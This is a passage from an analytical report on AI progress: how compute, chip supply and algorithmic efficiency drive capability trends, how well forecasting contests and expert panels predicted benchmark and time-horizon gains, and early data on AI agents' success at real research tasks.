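| Field | Gain from ten times the compute | Yearly growth in compute | Share of variation that compute explains |
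|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 38% | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 95% | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | Error smaller by 0.33°F | 51% | 94% |
| Predicting how proteins fold | 6.7 points out of 100 | 145% | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 70% | 85% |

Chess is an example of why the computation needed for further progress rises so steeply. If each player has ten possible moves at every turn, a program that looks four moves ahead has 10,000 positions to evaluate, and one that looks six moves ahead has a million. In weather forecasting, doubling the resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times the computation. The US weather agency's computing power grew nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017. From 1972 to 2017, the average error of its three-day forecasts fell from 5.8°F to 3.0°F.

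Whether progress is linear depends on the scale here too. A gain of 242 Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by about four, so in chess the odds rise as roughly the 0.6 power of compute and grow exponentially over time. This objection applies less to degrees of temperature. Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws to the same records, with very small exponents between 0.02 and 0.11. These mostly explained about as much of the variation as the logarithmic formula. Over the range they studied, a power law with so small an exponent is almost indistinguishable from a logarithm.

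Some of the evidence is thin. The protein figures come from only five models, because almost none of the roughly 200 publications Thompson and colleagues reviewed included the amount of compute used. The oil figures come from BP alone, because the researchers dropped three other companies for lack of reliable data.

The percentages in the last column probably overstate the contribution of compute. Programs improved while computers got faster, and a statistical fit attributes to compute the effects of everything that improved alongside it. Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers in these fields know from experiments that compute helps. The weather agency, for example, can let a forecast run for two hours instead of one and see whether it improves. But such experiments don't show how much of the past progress came from compute. The paper also cites a study in which a modern chess program,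 running on a 1994 personal computer, would have played at the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov. IBM needed a supercomputer to reach that level a few years later. This is hard to reconcile with a fit that attributes only 12% of the progress in chess to everything except compute.

### The researchers behind Moore's law

Chess programmers and weather forecasters could afford exponential growth in compute largely because chips kept getting cheaper. That also required a growing input. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split the growth of a technology into two factors:

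growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could sustain exponential growth forever. To test whether it was constant for Moore's law, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the wage of highly educated workers to get an effective number of researchers. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density kept doubling about every two years. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. The factor ranges from 8 to 26 under other ways of counting industry-wide research.

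Over 43 years there were about 21 doublings, so each took roughly 14% more research than the one before. If the number of researchers had stopped growing, and each doubling had then taken 14% longer than the last, chips would have become about 14 times as dense over the next ten years instead of 32 times, and about 80 times as dense over twenty years instead of 1,000 times. A forecaster who saw only the straight line on the logarithmic plot would have had no warning of this slowdown.

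Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the study, objects to treating exponential growth as normal. After some 25 doublings, chips were more than 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling would add as many transistors as all the earlier ones together, so it is hardly surprising that it takes more people. Productivity, measured in transistors added per researcher, had soared. This is a fair objection to the word "harder" in the study's title, but it doesn't change the practical conclusion that exponential growth lasted because the industry kept hiring.

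### How fast are AI's inputs growing?

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four- to sixfold. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Since 2023, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 1.5-fold a year. Multiplying these two growth rates gives about 5.2, close to the measured growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, then, about three-quarters of the growth has come from spending more and one-quarter from getting more performance per dollar.

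Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated it in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, starting with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods, so comparing them shows the effect of more compute without better algorithms. Across a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, the time horizon was roughly proportional to compute to the power of 0.45, so ten times the compute made it about 2.8 times as long. METR's time horizons grew faster than this relationship and the growth in compute would predict. Whitfill and colleagues attributed the rest to algorithms, which would have had to become 3.5 times as efficient every year (95% interval: about 2 to 37).

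If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year and compute grows fivefold, effective compute grows 17.5-fold a year, and compute accounts for 56% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Compute's share is about 70% at the low end of the interval for algorithmic improvement and about 30% at the high end.

Even a precise split wouldn't fully explain the pace of progress. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning training have improved by 6 points a year. Training compute grew at about the same rate throughout, so something other than the amount of training compute changed in 2024. Tenfold growth in compute went with a gain of about 20 points on the faster trend and about 9 on the slower one.

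### A worked example of a slowdown

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 15-fold. Suppose also that the time horizon doubles every four months, or eightfold a year. If the time horizon is a power of effective compute, then 15^γ = 8, and

γ = ln(8) / ln(15) ≈ 0.77

If growth in training compute slows to twofold a year while algorithms keep improving at the same rate, effective compute grows sixfold a year. The time horizon then grows by a factor of 6^0.77, or about 4, each year, and its doubling time lengthens from four months to about six.

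The example assumes that γ stays the same, that only effective compute affects the time horizon, and that algorithms improve at the same pace however much compute researchers have. The threefold figure for algorithms has only a modest effect on the result. With any figure from 2 to 37, and γ recalculated to match the eightfold growth, the new doubling time would be between about five and seven months.

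The third assumption matters much more. To find better algorithms, researchers have to run experiments, and experiments need compute. Whitfill and colleagues build this into their model using an equation much like the one Ord uses for AI-run research, but with experimental compute E as the input instead of labour:

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, λ measures how much extra compute helps, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. For A to grow at a steady rate, the rise in E^λ has to cancel the fall in A^(−β), and that happens when

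growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

If compute for training and compute for experiments grow at the same rate, a slowdown in that growth slows algorithmic progress, and growth in the time horizon, by the same proportion. Twofold growth is 43% as fast as fivefold growth on a logarithmic scale, so the time horizon would grow 43% as fast and its doubling time would lengthen from four months to more than nine.

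| Scenario | Yearly growth in effective compute | Doubling time | Growth in time horizon over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 15-fold | 4 months | 64-fold |
| Compute slows, algorithms don't | 6-fold | 6 months | 16-fold |
| Compute slows and algorithms slow with it | 3.2-fold | 9.3 months | 6-fold |

All three scenarios are exponential. On a logarithmic plot, the slowdown would bend the line once, to a gentler slope, whereas a logistic curve would keep flattening.

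Whitfill and colleagues applied their proportional rule to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 under the simple trend, and an 80% success rate seven years later than that trend implies. These dates already look late because METR's data have moved well above the seven-month trend that Whitfill and colleagues started from, but the rule doesn't depend on the starting point.

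Their evidence for the rule is limited to two families of models, and the line flattens somewhat for the largest models. If that flattening is real, each further gain takes more compute than the last, and the delays grow. In a version of the forecast that allows for it, one-week tasks arrive seven years late instead of two. Accounting for human researchers changes the forecast less. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth in compute would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

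### Money, chips and power

The leading developers have been able to grow their compute faster than the supply of chips because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If both companies grow fourfold a year from a combined share of 20%, and the world's stock keeps tripling, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world produces chips.

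To sustain fourfold growth at that point, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, even with better chips. If it invested perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, nearly 1% of the world's economic output, it would need to invest over $8 trillion by 2030. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. It does not expect progress to stop, because companies that stopped raising their investment would still add more and better chips every year.

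Building also takes longer as projects grow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a developer can buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year, but needs one to two years for a new data centre, two to three for a very large one or a large power plant, and four to five for a new chip factory. Investors who want to see returns before committing more money must wait longer each time. Overall, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. The estimate could be too pessimistic, since xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

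Developers have also increased training compute by lengthening training runs, by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense because newer chips and methods overtake them. Epoch AI expects developers to reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029. If nothing replaced this source of growth, fivefold annual growth in compute would fall to about 3.6-fold. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts a sharper slowdown, with compute growing only a third or a quarter as fast after 2027–2029, which would turn fivefold growth into roughly 1.5- to 1.7-fold.

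None of these limits had clearly slowed the leading companies by late 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The lead-time estimate had assumed that OpenAI's stock of compute would grow 2.2-fold. Money was still coming in too. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI had tripled its annualised revenue in a year, to over $40 billion. However, growth in the wider supply of chips has slowed. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grew sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

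Analysts have also predicted a slowdown too early. A report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that the cost of training and the supply of chips would stop compute growth from lasting, and that the slowdown might already have begun. According to the report, one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as a landmark model of 2012, which is about 5.3-fold growth a year. Growth since 2020 has been almost as fast. Epoch AI's own publications differ on the outlook, and its dashboard says current trends appear set to continue through 2030.

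### Could better algorithms make up the difference?

In the worked example, if compute growth fell from fivefold to twofold a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 7.5-fold a year, instead of threefold, to make up the difference. On a logarithmic scale, that is 1.8 times the present pace. An increase of that size is plausible, given METR's view that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled and that AI assistance caused most of the increase.

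Developers have already used better methods in place of more compute once. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, they paused the rapid growth of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, partly because they had run out of chips and partly because researchers had found cheaper ways to improve performance. Running models has also become more efficient. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while the underlying compute grew 2.6-fold.

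But AI-assisted research needs compute too. In Ord's model, the supply of AI research labour is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the AI systems, so it grows more slowly when compute does. Researchers also use AI agents so heavily that the agents compete for the same chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments limit progress and labour doesn't, so in their model AI researchers can't make up for missing compute however good they become. If that assumption is wrong, the nine-month doubling time is too pessimistic.

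### Forecasting from a cause

A forecaster can't determine whether compute drives the trend by fitting a line to past time horizons, because compute has grown steadily for as long as the time horizon has. Moore's and Wright's laws are hard to separate for the same reason. Whitfill and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models of different sizes made with the same methods. Unlike the fitted line, evidence of that kind lets a forecaster predict what will happen when compute growth changes.

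This also makes the forecast easier to test. Suppose compute growth falls to twofold a year in 2028. Over the next two years, the time horizon would grow 64-fold if the fitted line continued, but 16-fold under the worked example, or 6-fold if algorithms slowed down too. METR's readings are usually accurate to within about a factor of two, so measurements of a few models could be enough to distinguish the first forecast from the last. If the time horizon's growth slowed by about the predicted amount, that would be strong evidence for the causal account, because few people would have predicted that growth rate without it.

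Knowing one cause isn't enough, though. A forecaster who knew in early 2024 that compute would keep growing fivefold would have expected capabilities to keep improving at the same pace. She would have missed the speed-up that came with reasoning models unless she also knew that the return on compute was about to change.

A forecaster can see some of the inputs early, because large data centres take about two years to build. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and in November 2026 it was equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At that pace it would reach about 6 million by January 2028. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by then. Another company may build a larger site, and developers can spread a training run across several sites. A forecaster can start checking for both possibilities more than a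 year before the models arrive.

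## Did experts and forecasters foresee recent AI gains?

Forecasters badly underestimated AI progress in 2021 and 2022, came close on most benchmarks in 2025, and underestimated the growth of the time horizon in 2026. A forecast can be too low because the forecaster assumed linear growth, because she chose too slow an exponential, or because one result arrived years before anyone expected it. To tell these causes apart, we need to know what people predicted and what a simple extrapolation would have given on the same date.

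### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley started a contest to forecast the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June each year from 2022 to 2025. Professional forecasters on the Hypermind platform competed for $5,000 per benchmark. The two most closely watched benchmarks were MATH, a set of maths competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from school to postgraduate level.

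Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) gives the first results. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest opened. Forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasts. AI systems also improved somewhat faster than forecast at recognising actions in videos, but more slowly than forecast at recognising images altered to fool them.

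There was almost no earlier data on MATH to extrapolate, but the forecasters also expected a score of just over 50% by June 2025. A straight line from 6.9% to 50% gives about 17% for June 2022, and constant percentage growth gives about 11%. The forecast of 12.7% lies between the two. Both curves would have missed the actual score by more than 30 points, so the choice between them hardly mattered.

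Google published the 50.3% result, from a model called Minerva, on the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%, so if the contest had closed a day earlier, the forecasters would have been too optimistic about MATH by nearly six points.

Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range people could enter, which made some forecasts look more confident than the forecasters were, but this doesn't explain the error in the MATH forecast. Eli Lifland, who took part and later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thought the result would very probably have landed above his 95th percentile without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores for 2026 without that limit. The June 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

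Machine-learning researchers would probably have done worse than the forecasters. Steinhardt himself was surprised that the forecasters expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and at least one person told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

In the second year, forecasters who had taken the Minerva result into account did well. Steinhardt registered forecasts in July 2022, listing the ways scores might improve and how much each might add. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH record reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and that the MMLU record was at the 66th percentile. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information, yet the MMLU result again fell far outside their range.

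Thinking about the sources of improvement gave a better forecast for that year than extending either simple curve. A straight line through the last two MATH records would have reached 100% by June 2023, and an exponential would have reached an impossible score of nearly 500%.

The original forecast for MATH accuracy in June 2025 was far too low. The Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025.

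### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast and argued for four months, making their last changes on 31 October. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of the first 38 questions to resolve. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened in AI, and its last column gives the likelihood ratio between the two groups. QuALITY is a test of reading long texts.

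| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' view over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1, but better reasoning raises all four scores, so the true ratio is much smaller. The ratio also reflects the value of knowing the field, since nobody had asked either group to assume exponential progress. This is an argument for asking AI experts rather than generalists for a baseline forecast of AI progress.

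The pattern was different outside AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that continued the current trend. Those rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still not clearly better than extrapolating the trend.

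The same superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about green technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did.

Their forecasts of spending on AI were low from the start. Hadshar, who analysed the tournament with the institute, reports that the median forecast for the cost of 2024's largest AI experiment was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts. Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. Superforecasters' forecasts up to 2050 implied that spending would grow by 6–11% a year, and experts' forecasts implied 6–20%. Epoch AI used a range of 34–91%, based on past trends. Over six years, spending would less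 than double at 11% a year, but would grow almost sixfold at 34% and nearly 50-fold at 91%. Epoch AI later estimated that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, which is faster than any of these rates.

A forecast to 2050 has to allow for spending to level off eventually, so a low average over 26 years isn't absurd in itself, but the 2024 figures are harder to defend.

### The forecasts for 2025

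By the end of 2024, people who followed AI had become much better at predicting benchmark scores a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which 421 people, mostly readers of the AI Digest newsletter and its posts on X, forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, a score of 1 matches a strong human solution.

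| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two medians were almost exactly right and one was too high. Some respondents had an advantage because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was running. That announcement raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% and the SWE-bench record from 55% to about 72%.

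The survey also allows a rough comparison between respondents who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 and those who expected this later. The first group forecast faster progress on benchmarks and was slightly less accurate, though the difference was too small to mean much. More sceptics would have made this a better test, since 90% of respondents expected such machines by 2040.

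Revenue surprised forecasters most. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting value of $4.7 billion that was months out of date. But many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, and even tripling the correct starting value of about $6.4 billion gives only $19 billion. These respondents were extrapolating exponentially, but with too low a growth rate.

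### Two forecasts of the time horizon

The time horizon suits this kind of test better than percentage scores because it has no ceiling and METR had published a growth rate for it. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts and superforecasters it surveys regularly, to forecast the longest 80% time horizon any AI system would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5, and a sample of the general public 3.

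On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), that result was already within the range of the median forecasts, more than seven months before the forecast date.

Ajeya Cotra had made a similar forecast in January for the 50% time horizon and explained her reasoning in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026). The record was then 4 hours 49 minutes, and METR's long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised her median to 24 hours because the recent pace might have been faster. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was about 40.

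The table compares both forecasts with three simple extrapolations to 31 December 2026. The straight lines continue the average monthly gain since Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. They are rough because METR changed its tasks during that period.

| | Panel, 80% horizon | Cotra, 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.3 hours | 10 hours |
| Doubling every seven months | 3.4 hours | 18 hours |
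| Doubling every four months | 6.4 hours | 47 hours |
| Median forecast | 3.4 hours (experts) | 24 hours |

The panel's answer almost exactly matches METR's old seven-month doubling trend and is well above the straight line. The match depends slightly on the starting date. If the April record came from a model that was already two months old, the seven-month trend gives 4.2 hours, a little above the panel's answer. With either starting date, the medians look like an exponential with an outdated growth rate.

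Cotra was quicker to change her mind. After METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she no longer found it plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. In Planned Obsolescence, she gave a new guess of more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

That may have been an overcorrection. GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, has a reported 50% time horizon of about 40 hours, which is her original 80th percentile. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as reports of METR's November update suggest, a new model at the end of December would reach about 85 hours. The panel's forecast looks worse. METR's 80% time horizons are usually a sixth to a quarter as long as its 50% ones, which would put Astra's between 7 and 10 hours, at least twice the panel's median for the end of the year.

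In her January post, Cotra also forecast that the best ECI score would rise from 154 to 169 over the year, continuing its recent rate of 15.5 points a year. This forecast, a straight line on a scale that behaves like a logarithm, held up better. It implied a score of about 163 by August, and the AI 2027 team used a figure of 161 for the best model at that time.

She also gave AI an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of 2026, and a 20% chance of managing each of five harder ones. If those probabilities were right, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by then. When she scored them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks (finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the mathematics olympiad) and probably a third. Of the harder ones, it had arguably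 managed only writing a publishable maths paper, and it was still far from being able to plan a wedding for 100 guests.

Cotra judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. The number of tasks completed is weaker evidence of faster progress, since three or four out of ten by mid-August is quite consistent with five by December. She also pointed out that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which are also easier for AI.

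### AI 2027 and forecasts of general AI

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, assumed much faster growth than any of the panels did. In it, AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. Its authors have graded it against events and found that actual progress has been slower. An early grading put the pace at about 65% of the scenario's. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) puts it at 70–90%, depending on which measures are included and how they are combined, and uses 75% as a working figure.

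Progress can earn a grade of 75% and still be exponential. A quantity that was forecast to double every four months would get that grade if it doubled every 5.3 months instead. It takes a series of grades to rule out linear growth, because a single grade is compatible with both. In the earlier example, the exponential forecast starts at 60 minutes and doubles every four months. If the time horizon actually grew by 15 minutes a month, it would reach 240 minutes after a year. The forecast predicted 240 minutes at month 8, so progress would be running at 67% of the predicted pace. After two years the time horizon would be 420 minutes, which the forecast predicted just after month 11, and the grade would have dropped to 47%.

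The grades for *AI 2027* have risen instead, which is modest evidence against linear growth, because its authors dropped some older predictions and revised one of their estimates between gradings. *AI 2027* also wrongly predicted that the public would be much more concerned about AI than it was, and that China would have merged its AI companies into a single project.

The slower pace delays the scenario's milestones. One milestone is AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lose its human programmers than the AI. It arrives in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's speed and in early 2028 at 60%.

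Forecasts of general AI have moved in both directions. According to Hadshar, the Metaculus crowd's median dates in October 2022 were 2028 for a weak form of general AI and 2040 for a strong one. One of the tournament's teams noted that the weak date had moved six years closer during 2022. In July 2026, Metaculus's own list of questions gave August 2028 for the weak form and October 2032 for the strong one. The strong date had moved eight years closer, but the weak one had barely changed in almost four years, a period that included ChatGPT and reasoning models. If forecasters had kept underestimating progress, both dates should have kept moving closer.

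Experts gave a later date for advanced AI in 2026 than in 2022, but the 2026 definition was much harder to meet, so the later date doesn't show that they had lowered their expectations. In the 2022 tournament, "advanced AI" meant a system that could pass a two-hour Turing test and a few other exams, and the experts' median date was 2046. For the 2026 panel, general AI meant a system that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every non-physical occupation. The median expert gave 2050 as the year by which it would exist, if it arrived this century at all. The superforecasters' date moved earlier, from 2060 in the tournament to 2047 on the panel.

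The forecaster Nate Silver predicted that AI would need 10–15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it within one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. The institute has since concluded, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that the best systems have probably caught up on its own test, although the error ranges still overlap. Cowen looks right so far, but neither man predicted a growth curve, so his success is weak evidence about whether progress is incremental or exponential.

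### Is exponential growth bias to blame?

Forecasts may be too low because people underestimate exponential growth, as psychologists have found in experiments. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extrapolate by intuition from series such as a pollution index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years. This index multiplies by about 2.7 each year, so five years later it should reach roughly 22,000. If it instead kept rising by 93 a year, as it did in the last year, it would reach only 613. In experiments of this kind, it was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand didn't help, and neither did experience of growth in daily life.

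Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants behaved as if they had perceived too small an exponent and then partly made up for it by scaling their answers up, rather than extrapolating in a perfectly straight line. Suppose a time horizon starts at 60 minutes and doubles every four months, but a forecaster perceives only half the true growth rate. She expects 170 minutes after a year instead of 480. Someone who deliberately assumed a doubling time of eight months would give the same number, so we can't identify a bias from the forecast alone.

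Judging by the reasoning they wrote down, the tournament's teams seem to have understood compounding. One question asked how much more efficient the training of image-recognition systems would become. Efficiency had risen 44-fold in seven years, and one team correctly calculated that the same rate would give a further 8.7-fold gain in four years and 222-fold by 2030. Another team doubted that such a rate could last, writing that "such levels usually revert to the mean".

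One team pointed out that an earlier exponential trend in spending had implied an experiment costing at least $200 million by 2021, whereas GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million. These forecasters knew about the exponential trend and rejected it, partly because they had seen one fail. They were willing to predict steep growth when they believed in it, as their optimism about carbon capture shows.

The best evidence for the bias comes from the 2026 panel, which also forecast when AI would complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, which matches the experts' forecast for the end of 2026, it reaches eight hours in September 2027. The experts' median answer was 2030, later than even a straight line through their own forecast, which reaches eight hours in late 2028. The superforecasters' answer of 2028 falls almost exactly on such a line, and the public's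 answer was 2037.

The panel's near-term forecasts were close to the exponential and its long-term forecasts were far below it, as Wagenaar and Sagaria would have predicted. But the panel may have had other reasons to expect progress to slow, and the median date and the median level may come from different people.

A real change in the trend explains the forecasts for the end of 2026 at least as well. The seven-month doubling was the best summary of METR's data for 2019 to 2025, but the pace then increased. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026) notes that METR's original report mentioned that the doubling time since 2024 might be only three to five months. That estimate rested on just six data points, so a careful forecaster could reasonably have given it little weight. By April 2026 there was much more evidence for the faster pace, so the panel had less of an excuse than Cotra did in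 January. The same post predicted that the pace would drop back in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figures did not yet show this.

MATH scores cannot exceed 100%, but we can remove the effect of that ceiling by looking at the odds of a correct answer. These odds rose nearly 14-fold between August 2021 and June 2022, a little over twofold in the next year, and eightfold in the 18 months to January 2025. No single doubling time fits those gains, so even a forecaster without the bias would have gone wrong by assuming one. Ceilings can also make people too optimistic. Some respondents to the 2025 survey argued that benchmark scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-shaped curve, and expected SWE-bench to end near 90%, but it ended at 81%.

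Long-range forecasts are wrong partly because forecasters mispredict inputs such as spending and algorithmic progress. Hadshar put the tournament's forecasts of both into a model by Epoch AI that predicts when AI will transform the economy. The model's median date was 2036 with Epoch AI's own inputs, 2052 with the experts' and 2065 with the superforecasters'.

The superforecasters' low inputs still can't explain most of their scepticism. The model gives a 76% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with Epoch AI's inputs and 53% with the superforecasters' inputs. When the institute asked the superforecasters directly, their median answer was under 4%. The direct question set a demanding standard for transformation, a year of at least 15% economic growth, but much of the remaining gap is probably because the superforecasters don't believe that more computing power will lead to transformative AI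 as soon as the model projects.

### What pattern of errors would show that ordinary foresight was enough?

These explanations predict different errors as a forecast reaches further ahead. Suppose again that the time horizon really does double every four months. We can measure an error in doublings, as

error = log₂(actual value / forecast)

so that an error of 1 means the actual value was twice the forecast. The table compares three forecasters who start from the right level. The first expects the right doubling time but doesn't foresee a single model that is twice as good as the trend implies, and whose lead persists. The second expects a doubling every seven months. The third draws the straight line from the earlier example, adding 15 minutes a month to a starting value of 60.

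| Cause of the error | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unexpected jump | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Doubling time too long | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Straight line | 1 | 3.2 | 5.7 |

The three errors are nearly the same after one year, so most of the contests and panels described here can't distinguish them. They are easy to tell apart after three years because the jump leaves a constant error, the wrong doubling time produces an error that grows steadily, and the straight line falls behind faster and faster.

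If ordinary foresight had been enough, well-informed people who did not assume an exponential would have forecast too high about as often as too low, even two or three years ahead, and outcomes would have fallen within their ranges about as often as they expected. Most importantly, people who did assume an exponential would have been no more accurate. The benchmark forecasts for 2025 come closest to this, with small errors in both directions on several tests and no clear difference between respondents who expected human-level AI sooner and those who expected it later. But these forecasts covered only one year and used a percentage scale.

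Of these exercises, only Steinhardt's contest lets us compare the same forecasters' errors less than one year and nearly four years ahead. Their MATH forecast for June 2022 was too low by 2.8 doublings of the odds of a correct answer. Their forecast for June 2025 was too low by at least 4.2 doublings, since the record had already reached 94.8% in January. The second forecast was for a date four times as far ahead, but its error was only about one and a half times as large. That looks much more like a single jump than a straight line, and it fits what happened on the day the first forecasts fell due.

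The tournament's forecasters predicted spending for both 2024 and 2030, which will allow a longer test. If their 2024 forecasts were too low only because the AI boom caused a one-time jump in spending, their 2030 forecasts should be too low by about the same factor. If they underestimated the growth rate, the factor should be much larger for 2030.

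## Do the trends measured in tests appear in real work?

AI agents are getting better at real research work inside AI companies, but the tasks they can handle there are much shorter than those they complete in tests. Whether they are also improving more slowly at real work than in tests depends on how reliable we need them to be. The best evidence comes from OpenAI, which in 2026 began publishing how often its coding agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them.

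### What OpenAI and Google measured

METR starts from a fixed set of tasks, while OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) looks at whatever OpenAI's researchers asked an agent to do. OpenAI grouped these tasks by the estimated time a person would need and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. "Researcher" meant anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

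Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people often had to step in. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour group.

In November OpenAI published an update, with success rates for agents working on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

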